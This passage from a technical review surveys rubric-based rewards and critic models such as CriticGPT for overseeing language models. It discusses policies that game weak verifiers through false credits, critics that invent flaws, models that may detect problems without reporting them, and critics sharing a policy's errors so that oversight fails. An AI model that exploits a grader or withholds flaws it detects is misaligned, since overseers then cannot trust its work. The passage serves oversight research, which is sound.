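Gunjal and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 policy of the same size, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tried the weighted fraction and a looser method, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. The looser method worked better overall. A policy trained with it did up to 31% better on HealthBench and 7% better on GPQA Diamond than a policy rewarded by a single score without a rubric.

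The GPQA result is stronger evidence than the HealthBench one because GPQA answers are checked against an answer key. But 7% is a relative gain, which for a model with 40% accuracy would be less than three percentage points. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so part of the gain could come from learning to write answers that this particular grader scores highly.

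In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Some of the rewards used a reference answer as a substitute for expert guidance.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall score, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| One overall score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, writer sees no reference answer | 32.0% |
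| Machine-written rubric, writer sees a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. A developer who already has good reference answers therefore gains only about 4 points by turning them into rubrics.

Mahmoud's experiments partly confirm these gains. They used the same weak verifier but a different model as the HealthBench grader, and the score still rose, so the policies did learn to include more of what physicians had asked for. But including more of this content doesn't necessarily make answers more accurate. The policy trained with the strong verifier improved even more on HealthBench, yet judges without the rubric slightly preferred the untrained model's answers to HealthBench prompts.

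### Expert-written and machine-written rubrics

The last three rows of the table compare expert-written and machine-written rubrics in training most directly. When the model writing the rubrics could see a reference answer, its rubrics did as well as the physicians', since the 1.1-point difference is too small to mean much. Without one, they did about 3 points worse. The physicians' rubrics even had an advantage, because the test used criteria from the same project. But the test measured only how well answers met such criteria, so it would not reveal errors that both kinds of rubric ignore.

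Machine-written rubrics did much worse than human-written ones in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a judge can pick the answer people preferred in each of 1,147 pairs. For each prompt, two human annotators independently wrote a short rubric without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. Judges that wrote their own rubrics chose correctly about 58% of the time, and giving them the human rubrics raised accuracy by 27 points. Judges without any rubric were close to chance or below it.

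Zhang, Zhou and colleagues selected difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. This probably explains much of the difference from Gunjal's result. Such pairs matter for training, though, because optimization pushes a policy to produce more answers of this kind. The human-written rubrics often contained requirements that the prompt only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the user doesn't ask for them.

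Machine-written rubrics can also cover the right topics without specifying the right answer. An invented figure would satisfy a criterion such as "states the company's profit margin" as well as the correct one would. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) compared generated rubrics for financial research with rubrics by experts. When a match had to include the expected value, such as a particular figure, its own method reproduced between 41% and 81% of the experts' criteria, depending on the test. Two other methods matched more of the experts' criteria when the value did not have to match, but one of the two produced the rankings of answers least like the experts' on all three tests.

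Experts' rubrics also vary from one expert to another. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators each wrote rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two people's rubrics for the same case typically differed in length by 3.6 criteria. In one case, the annotators' scores ranged from 0% to 100%. After working independently, the annotators reviewed the machine-written rubrics and judged all of them acceptable or mainly acceptable. Their approval is limited evidence of quality, because approving sensible criteria is easier than noticing missing ones.

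Experts may also assign weights badly. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined expert-written rubrics from two tests of AI agents. In 10 of the 48 rubrics for which they could compare weights with importance, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. But GPT-5.5 judged importance by simulating a panel of five experts, so some of these reversals may reflect its mistakes. In Gunjal's experiments, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional did not lower the HealthBench score (38.8% without labels, 37.2% with them), which suggests that moderate errors in weighting do little harm.

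### Attempts at repair

Some fixes change the verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses an ordinary program to check whichever criteria it can, and a language model to judge the rest, showing the model only the material it needs. This should prevent some false credits, but a program can't check most of the medical and scientific claims in Mahmoud's rubrics.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random 30 to 50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step. They did this because many rubrics share generic criteria such as "well-organized", so a policy can learn one template that earns credit on almost every prompt. They scored all the answers in a group with the same shortened rubric so that GRPO could compare them fairly.

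Randomly dropping a share f of the criteria shrinks the differences between answers' scores on average, but GRPO then rescales them, so the real change is added noise. The variance of this noise is proportional to f(1 − f), which is largest when f is one-half. The noise mostly affects answers that lead their group because of a single heavily weighted criterion, while an answer that is better in many small ways keeps most of its lead. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an unproven intuition for why dropout might discourage shortcuts.

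GPT-4o-mini was the verifier for training Qwen3 policies, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers on separate tests. The table shows results for the largest policy, which has eight billion parameters. "Late average" covers steps 400 to 600, and false credits are criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected.

| Subject and method | Best score | Late average | Late false credits |
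|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout removed 8% of the late false credits in medicine and 21% in science, far less than Mahmoud and colleagues achieved by switching to a better verifier. Scores still fell after their peak with dropout. In science, they dropped 16.4 points from the best score, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

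The medical gains may be due to chance. Almost every setting had only one run, but a medical policy with four billion parameters had two runs with the same dropout settings. The late averages of those two runs were 26.2 and 23.1, and this 3.1-point difference is larger than the 1.9 points that dropout gained in the table. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be noise, and dropout also helped smaller policies in science.

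Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together. If three criteria test for nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block raises that to 50%. Late averages were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher with blocks than with ordinary dropout. The largest gain came from the policy with repeated runs, but in that policy's earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored about a point higher.

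Stopping at the right time would have helped more than dropout. The best checkpoints without dropout scored 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, higher than late checkpoints with dropout. The peak is hard to recognize because the verifier's score keeps rising. A developer can check periodically with a stronger model, or use a signal that Mahmoud and colleagues found in the policy itself. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. While this likelihood is rising relative to the likelihood with the rubric in view, the policy is still learning to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

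In that experiment, the panel scored the untrained medical model's answers at 0.75 when the model was given the rubric and 0.25 when it was not. The best checkpoint trained with the weak verifier reached only 0.38 when answering without the rubric. The untrained model could already meet most of the criteria, so much of a rubric score measures how well a model predicts what the rubric's writer wanted.

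Dropout and early stopping don't add missing criteria. If the full rubric ignores a false claim, every part of it does too, so the answer loses no points for it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to find such gaps before training starts. In their method, a language model deliberately writes a bad answer that still meets every criterion. If a judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric until the answer loses points, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia, and the revised rubric caught the mistake.

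Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, each pair containing a better and a worse answer. Rubrics that a model had written directly from the prompt identified the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for the revised rubrics. The revisions removed about 23% of the errors made with the direct rubrics. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists. Most of the gain depended on having the model write an actual bad answer, since accuracy was only 71.7% when it just described possible weaknesses in the rubric.

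Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 ordinary chat prompts. Policies trained with the revised rubrics came first on 13 of 15 measures. In head-to-head comparisons adjusted for answer length, the win rate of a seven-billion-parameter policy was 28.9% before training, 30.2% after training with direct rubrics and 33.6% after training with revised ones. So even unrevised, machine-written rubrics improved answers slightly, unlike in Mahmoud's experiments. The chat prompts may require fewer risky factual claims than medical questions do, and training on only 2,000 prompts may have been too short for the damage to appear. The researchers did not track false credits during training, so their evidence that the method prevents reward hacking is indirect.

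The attacking model also has to guess what a policy will do. Developers could instead revise the rubric during training, when the policy's actual answers show which faults it has learned. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as a next step, along with more criteria that penalize specific faults. Generic penalties may not be enough, since in Gunjal's experiments, removing the machine-written penalty criteria left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%.

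Revising rubrics during training creates new risks, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes as feedback loops and criterion drift. If a model revises the criteria in response to the policy's answers, and the policy then trains on the revised criteria, the criteria and the policy can both move away from what people wanted while the score keeps rising. A fixed set of expert-graded answers, kept out of training, would show whether this was happening.

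## Critic models that point out flaws in summaries and code

Rubric writers have to guess which mistakes a model will make. A critic model comments on the finished answer, so it can point out a false claim that no criterion covers. The rater then decides whether the criticism is right. This helps when a specific criticism is easier to check than to come up with. A rater who would not think to test a program on an empty list can run that test in seconds once a critic suggests it.

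### Eight critiques of each summary

Two OpenAI experiments established the method. In the first, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had raters look for flaws in short summaries of one aspect of a longer text. In one example, a story takes place in the video game Minecraft, but the summary of its setting mentions only a medieval kingdom. Saunders and colleagues trained a language model on human-written critiques of such summaries. The same model also wrote summaries.

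Raters had to list every flaw they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques by the model and could adopt any of them with a click. The summaries came from the model, from people writing in good faith, and from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. Only the deliberately flawed summaries came with a record to check the raters' lists against, because their writers had noted what they hid.

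Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them. The critiques cut misses by about a quarter, from 73% to 55%. Each rate has a standard error of five points, so the difference is about two and a half times its own standard error.

The writers also judged the raters' complaints, and accepted as valid 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made without. Because assisted raters complained more, valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The study could not measure how often the extra invalid complaints kept a good summary from being approved.

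The critiques made raters harsher. Unassisted raters found fault with 54% of the model's own summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, while assisted raters found fault with 78% and gave an average of 4.9. Some of the additional flaws were serious, but most were minor, and Saunders and colleagues concede that some were nitpicks. Raters edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Raters found no flaw in over 30% of the best model's summaries, compared with less than 15% of the weakest model's. As models got larger, their critiques of their own summaries improved even faster than the summaries did. But all these models had learned by imitating people, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether critiques would improve as quickly as the summaries if models learned to write both through reinforcement learning.

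### Flaws that a model detects but does not describe

A critic can only help with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues had also trained their model to judge whether an answer had a flaw, yes or no, so they could test whether it detected more than it described. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers chose between the answers in two ways. In the first, they took the answer that the yes-or-no judgment favored. In the second, the model criticized both answers, a person rated how serious each criticism was, and the researchers took the answer with the milder criticism. If the first method picks better answers, the yes-or-no judgment contains information that the critiques leave out.

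On summaries, the first method picked better answers, and its advantage was about the same for small and large models. It also did better on logic puzzles, but the critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading tests.

The worrying interpretation is that models detect problems without reporting them. But the yes-or-no judgment may also rely on clues that are not flaws. For instance, a model might recognize the style of a writer who often makes mistakes, and have no particular flaw to describe. Later work at OpenAI, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), also found cases where critics did better than a yes-or-no classifier. The researchers trained models to classify code by whether it contained a planted bug. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

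### Planting bugs to train CriticGPT

The critic in that second experiment was CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to comment on Python code written by ChatGPT. It quotes parts of the code and attaches a comment to each. One user asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with that name, and CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. It also criticized the function for only reading files, although the user hadn't asked for it to write them.

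Training a critic on human ratings raises the same problem that the critic is supposed to solve, because raters may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint about code is correct. McAleese and colleagues therefore made sure that most of the training examples contained a known bug. The work went in three steps:

1. A contractor edits an answer by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses it at least once in three attempts.
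2. The same contractor compares three critiques by models with this description. A form asks whether each one catches the planted bug, misses a serious problem, or includes trivial or invented ones, and how good it is overall.
3. The overall rankings train a reward model, and the critic trains against it, as in ordinary RLHF.

Contractors agreed more about which critique was better when they had a planted bug to refer to. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests. However, the reward still depends on the contractors' approval. A contractor who doesn't realize that a complaint is invented won't mark it down for being false, so the critic could learn to make false complaints that sound expert.

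### Coverage and hallucinated flaws

A critic that lists more problems is more likely both to catch a real bug and to report an imaginary one. McAleese and colleagues found that models that caught more bugs also hallucinated more. They developed a search procedure that lets a developer choose the balance between catching bugs and hallucinating them without retraining the critic.

The procedure forces the critic to quote a passage of code and comment on it. It generates four versions, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and makes the critic continue each with another quotation. Four rounds produce 28 candidate critiques, four in the first round and eight in each of the others. The procedure then picks the critique with the highest value of

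reward model score + λ × number of quoted passages

where λ sets the bonus for length. Suppose one critique has three quotations and a score of 2.0, and another has six and a score of 1.4. With λ = 0.1 the shorter one wins by 2.3 to 2.0, and with λ = 0.3 the longer one wins by 3.2 to 2.9. In most of the experiments, CriticGPT used a middle setting that gave about four comments per answer.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training a model. The best balance probably depends on how often the model is right. For example, a critic might expose 40% of wrong answers, while its false alarms make raters reject 5% of right ones. If 90 out of 100 answers are right, the critic would expose four wrong answers and make raters reject four or five right ones. If only half are right, it would expose 20 wrong answers and make raters reject two or three right ones.

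CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same code. Ordinary ChatGPT, when asked for a critique, also did much better than the contractors. The contractors came from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code and consult manuals. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each item. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower score mainly to their shorter reviews, and partly to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular software libraries.

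CriticGPT had an advantage in this test because it had trained on bugs of this kind, so the researchers also tested it on real ChatGPT mistakes that a rater had caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these mistakes to a person's 63% of the time. But this set leaves out the errors that no rater had caught, which matter most.

Other contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they evidently did little searching of their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more so than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer hallucinated and trivial problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. Contractors preferred these assisted critiques to an unaided person's 60% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's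 own.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

Finding more flaws is useful only if it improves ratings. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, most of them unrelated to code, that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors reviewed "flawless" answers again without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%.

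The two groups of answers are different, because contractors saw critiques only where the critic had flagged a problem. If the critic flagged a quarter of all the answers, marking down 24% of those would mean marking down 6% of the whole set, the same share as in the second look without critiques. If it flagged half, the share would be 12%. The critic clearly helped to decide which answers deserved another look, but we can't tell from the two percentages how much a critique helped a rater judge a given answer. There was also no answer key, so some of the 24% may be good answers that raters marked down because of a persuasive but false critique.

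In a smaller experiment where the correct answer was known, the critic didn't help significantly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage. They had generated many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but the critic, an early version without the search procedure, had only one attempt at each solution.

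This is a more direct test than counting planted bugs, since it measures whether approval moved towards correctness. It shows only that one critic from 2024 failed on hard problems, but most of the evidence for CriticGPT concerns the flaws it found rather than whether it corrected evaluators' verdicts.

### Whether assisted ratings train a better model

The decisive experiment would be to collect one set of ratings with the critic's help and one without, train a model on each, and compare the two models' code. McAleese and colleagues describe this experiment but did not run it because of the cost. They assumed that raters who catch more bugs will produce a better model, but acknowledge that this could be wrong if critics introduce consistent biases of their own. Since models learn to exploit consistent errors in their training ratings, a critic that made fewer mistakes than raters could still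 do more harm to the trained model.

Several later studies tested parts of this chain, mostly with language models in place of assisted raters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. The tasks were competition programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known solutions. The judge saw an answer, the stronger model's arguments for it and, in some runs, a critic's view. The critic could agree with the answer.

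For three of the five pairs of models, the critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. One critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The benefit could be smaller when compared with a judge who sees only the answer, because the judges in the comparison heard a one-sided defense, which makes judges more willing to accept an answer.

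The critic did not help in the other two pairs. In both, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less of its own checking after receiving a critique. This may explain CriticGPT's failure on competition code, although five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The drop in checking also resembles over-reliance in human raters.

However, AI judges may be poor substitutes for people in such experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people's judgments improved after they followed a debate between models, but results for AI judges were mixed. In one condition, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

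Other researchers did train policies with critics. *CriticSearch* (2025) compared the same small policies trained with a large critic, a small critic or no critic, on questions that require several web searches. The large critic gave the best average results. But the critics could see the correct answer during training, which a critic of open-ended work cannot. In *EnGRICH* (2026), people supplied the critiques. Adding up to 12,000 of them to a fixed set of 60,000 preference judgments steadily improved the reward model.

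In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model criticize a stronger model's answers, which the stronger model then revised. On a test of following precise instructions, a 3.8-billion-parameter critic raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 62% to 72%. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52%. Jin and colleagues did not test whether the stronger model would have done as well by revising without a critique. This matters because Saunders and colleagues had found that asking a model for several revisions and picking the best worked at least as well as using critiques.

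Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as if they had seen the critique. Accuracy on the instruction test rose from 62% to a peak of 69%. In a separate run on science questions, accuracy rose from 38% to 43% and then fell back to 39%. They used a critique only if it had led to a correct revision, so the training relied on an answer key. Their results show that some weak critiques are useful, but someone without an answer key would have to work out which ones.

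### Rewarding critics for real flaws

Researchers with answer keys can train critics by reinforcement learning without asking raters which critique they prefer. The obvious method is to reward the critic for judging the answer correctly. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for mathematical proofs that specialists had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The critic listed the problems in a proof and scored it, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the specialists' score.

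This reward does not depend on the critic's list of problems. If a proof deserves a 0 because its last step divides by zero, a critic that gives it 0 for an imaginary error in the first step still earns full reward. *RealCritic* (2025) found the same weakness in an earlier benchmark, which counted a critique as good whenever its verdict was right. A human rater reads the complaints and tries to verify them, so a right verdict with a made-up reason may be worse for the rater than no critique.

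Shao and colleagues therefore had specialists score the critiques themselves and trained a second model to predict those scores. They multiplied the critic's reward by the second model's score, so inventing a flaw now lowered the reward. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verdicts. But these quality scores came from the second model, so the critic may partly have learned to write critiques which that model scores highly.

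Shao and colleagues then used the critic as the reward for a policy that writes proofs. Specialists gave the policy's best proofs, found with a great deal of computing time, 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the highest human score was 90. Training against a critic can evidently produce work that specialists accept, at least in mathematics. They did not train another policy against the critic without the second model's checks, so the result doesn't show how much the more honest critiques contributed.

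Critics can also be rewarded when their critiques lead to better answers. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried three versions of this reward on school maths problems. In each, a fixed model solved the problem, the critic commented, and the model revised its solution. One version rewarded the critic when the revised answer was correct, and another rewarded it for improvement over the first answer. Both produced critics that were too cautious and left many wrong answers alone. The third version gave a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became right and 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. It produced critics that were too aggressive and led the model to change right answers to wrong ones.

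An example shows how the third reward encourages this. Suppose 30% of the first answers are wrong, and criticizing every answer corrects half of the wrong ones but makes 30% of the right ones wrong. Accuracy falls from 70% to 64%, but the critic's average reward is 0.15 + 0.49 × 0.2, or about 0.25, compared with 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 if it never criticizes.

Xi and colleagues got better results by training in two stages. They first rewarded only correct verdicts, then rewarded correct revisions while keeping a smaller reward for verdicts. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a three-billion-parameter critic trained this way gave correct verdicts 83% of the time, compared with 69% for the best earlier method that rewarded only revisions. Revised answers improved less, from 46% to 49% correct. The gain in verdicts is more relevant here because a critic for human raters needs good verdicts more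 than good suggestions for revision.

### Critiques of critiques

If a rater cannot tell whether a complaint is valid, another critic could examine it. Saunders and colleagues proposed this as a next step, and the second model in DeepSeekMath-V2 is an automated version. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied misleading answers, tested the idea with people in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They argue that judging a critique is easier than writing one, just as judging an answer is often easier than finding it.

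The researchers recruited 32 graduates, most of whom worked full-time as data annotators, and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people answered the questions. Others saw two people's answers with their reasoning, criticized them and chose an answer. A third group saw the answers along with two of these critiques and also chose an answer. Everyone had up to 20 minutes per question.

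The last step uses the work of five people, so a fair comparison is with a majority vote that takes about the same total effort. The table shows the better of two such votes, one among answers and one among critiques.

| Questions | Answering alone | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques | Best vote for equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% | 58% | 61% | 61% |
| School maths | 66% | 83% | 91% | 87% |
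| Chinese reading | 72% | 79% | 84% | 84% |
| Figure puzzles | 65% | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Civil service exam | 70% | 84% | 86% | 85% |

Accuracy rose at each step on every test, but voting raised it almost as much. The advantage over the best vote was at most four points, and with 64 questions per test, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about four to six points. Most of the benefit may therefore come from pooling several people's work, whether or not they criticize each other.

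Wen, Lou and colleagues also had people judge answers and critiques by Qwen2.5 models on harder questions, where the models did better than the people. On difficult maths, people alone got 44% right and the larger model got 63%. People who judged two of the model's answers got 69%, and those who also saw two of its critiques got 70%. Another layer of critiques lowered this to 66%. Across the two subjects and two models, the first layer of critiques raised accuracy in three of four cases, and the next lowered it in three of four. These differences are small for tests of this size, so it is unclear whether adding layers of critiques helps.

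These results may look better than they would in practice, because Wen, Lou and colleagues left out questions that a model always failed. They wanted its answers to vary, but the omitted questions are the ones on which two sample answers and two critiques are most likely to contain the same mistake.

When the models themselves did the judging, they rarely corrected such shared mistakes. Qwen2.5, with 14 billion parameters, gave the right answer 56% of the time if one of the two sample answers was right. If both were wrong, it gave the right answer only 1% of the time, and more layers of critique did not help. Gemma 2, with nine billion parameters, recovered from two wrong answers 14% of the time at the first layer and 3% at the third.

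### Errors that critic and policy share

A critic may miss an error for the same reason that the policy made it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much the errors of different models overlap. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

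similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models have accuracies a and b on questions with m options, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(m − 1). For two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, that is 65%. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its first choice.

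Suppose the two models are both right on 70% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 10%, so they agree on 80%. Their similarity is then 0.42. If one is the policy and the other is a critic that checks answers against its own, the critic will accept half of the policy's wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, it would accept only about 7%.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge, without an answer key, 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters accepted 71% of the answers by a small Qwen model and 67% of those by a much larger Llama model. But the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, where it got 51% of the questions right and the small Qwen model got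 41%.

This evidence is about verdicts on exam answers and shows only a correlation. A critic may also need less knowledge than a judge, since it can find a contradiction or a missing case without solving the whole problem. OpenAI's two critics found many flaws that people had missed, even though both were closely related to the models they criticized. In Saunders and colleagues' study, the same model wrote the summaries and the critiques, and CriticGPT started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint as the version of ChatGPT whose code it reviewed.

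Training a critic to find errors may reduce the overlap. When Shao and colleagues asked their proof-writing model to check its own proof as it wrote, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separately trained critic easily found flaws. They had created the proof writer by training a critic further, so the two models were also closely related. But general skill as a critic does not ensure that a model judges its own work well. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tested critics on reasoning about sound recordings, found that some of the strongest were considerably worse at judging their own reasoning than other models'.

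Developers could also use a critic from another company, but this may help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues tested 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and compared only pairs from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

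## AI comments in everyday code review and peer review

To test CriticGPT, OpenAI paid contractors to look for flaws in single answers. In everyday review, programmers and scientists check one another's work between other tasks, and someone must then decide whether to merge the code or publish the paper. An AI critic might give them more comments, better comments or better decisions, but extra comments may not be better ones, and even good comments may not change a decision. Researchers often count comments, which is easy, and then draw conclusions about decisions.

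### Developers who start from a machine-written review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers reviewed Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines. The researchers had planted 48 issues in 12 programs. About 14 were bugs, and the rest were problems such as duplicated code that made the programs harder to maintain. The developers worked without help, with a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), or with a review listing every planted issue, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as machine-generated. The researchers analyzed 24 reviews for each condition.

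| | No help | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Time per review (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines that drew a comment, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported about four more issues, but no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the others found by unaided developers 1.8, and the others raised by ChatGPT 1.6. For example, ChatGPT suggested explanatory comments for code that was fairly clear, but missed a bug that made a hexadecimal conversion use base 8 instead of 16.

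ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers working without help found 50%. If developers given ChatGPT's reviews had kept its issues and found half of the rest, they would have reported about 71%. The issues that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find. The experiment was small, and its results are compatible with anything from half to twice the unaided odds of finding a given issue. An increase from 50% to 71% would multiply the odds by about 2.4, slightly outside that range.

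Another likely reason is that ChatGPT's review directed the developers' attention. They kept 89% of its issues on average and mostly commented on the places it had marked. Each developer's review covered about as many lines with ChatGPT as without it, but different developers' reviews overlapped more. A team that gives two reviewers the same AI comments may therefore benefit less from the second review.

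The complete review shows what a much better critic could do. Developers kept nearly everything in it, so they reported nearly all the planted issues. But even this review did not save time, because developers still had to read and check the comments. The longer average times in the table could be due to chance. Every comment in the complete review was correct, so this condition can't show whether developers would have rejected false ones.

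Tufano and colleagues recommend but did not test showing people the AI's review only after they have finished their own. This should keep their search independent, though it would not make reviewing faster.

### Code reviewers in daily use

Newer AI reviewers can search a whole codebase and run the code, while ChatGPT saw only the program in its prompt. They comment on pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before merging. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer checks every pull request inside OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside. Authors change their code after 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of people's reactions to them are positive.

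Anthropic uses a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel and check one another's findings to remove false alarms. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The rise presumably includes the AI's own comments, so it doesn't show that people review more carefully. The real false alarm rate is probably higher than the share marked incorrect, because a busy engineer can ignore a doubtful finding without marking it.

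OpenAI tried to measure false alarms more directly by asking experienced engineers to rate comments on recent changes to open-source software. Its *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reports that GPT-5-Codex, a model trained for code review, made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. But in a talk on the project, Trębacz said that even these engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Trębacz had also dismissed comments on familiar code, then found after an hour's work that Codex was right. Quick reactions can therefore make an AI reviewer look worse than it is, as well as better.

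OpenAI deliberately gave up some coverage (the share of real problems the reviewer finds) for precision (the share of its comments that are right). Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will stop using a tool that wastes their time. They estimate the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to 20 minutes. The comment is worth posting if its chance of being right is above 37.5%. A comment that would save only five minutes isn't worth posting even if it is certain to be right, which is why OpenAI discourages comments on style.

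When a critic helps to train a model, OpenAI prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerates more false alarms than in everyday review, since no developer has to read them. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard against such a critic may learn to write overly cautious code. So the critic that developers like best may not be the best source of a training reward, and its record in daily use is weak evidence of how well it would work as one.

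A preference for precision also makes a review without comments less informative. Suppose 20% of changes contain a serious bug, and the reviewer catches half of these and never raises a false alarm. About 11% of the changes it passes without comment will still contain a serious bug. Trębacz reports that people at OpenAI have started to treat a clean review as a sign that code is safe to release. The company recommends using Codex in addition to human reviewers, but having it there may make them less careful.

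### Why an accepted comment may not be a caught error

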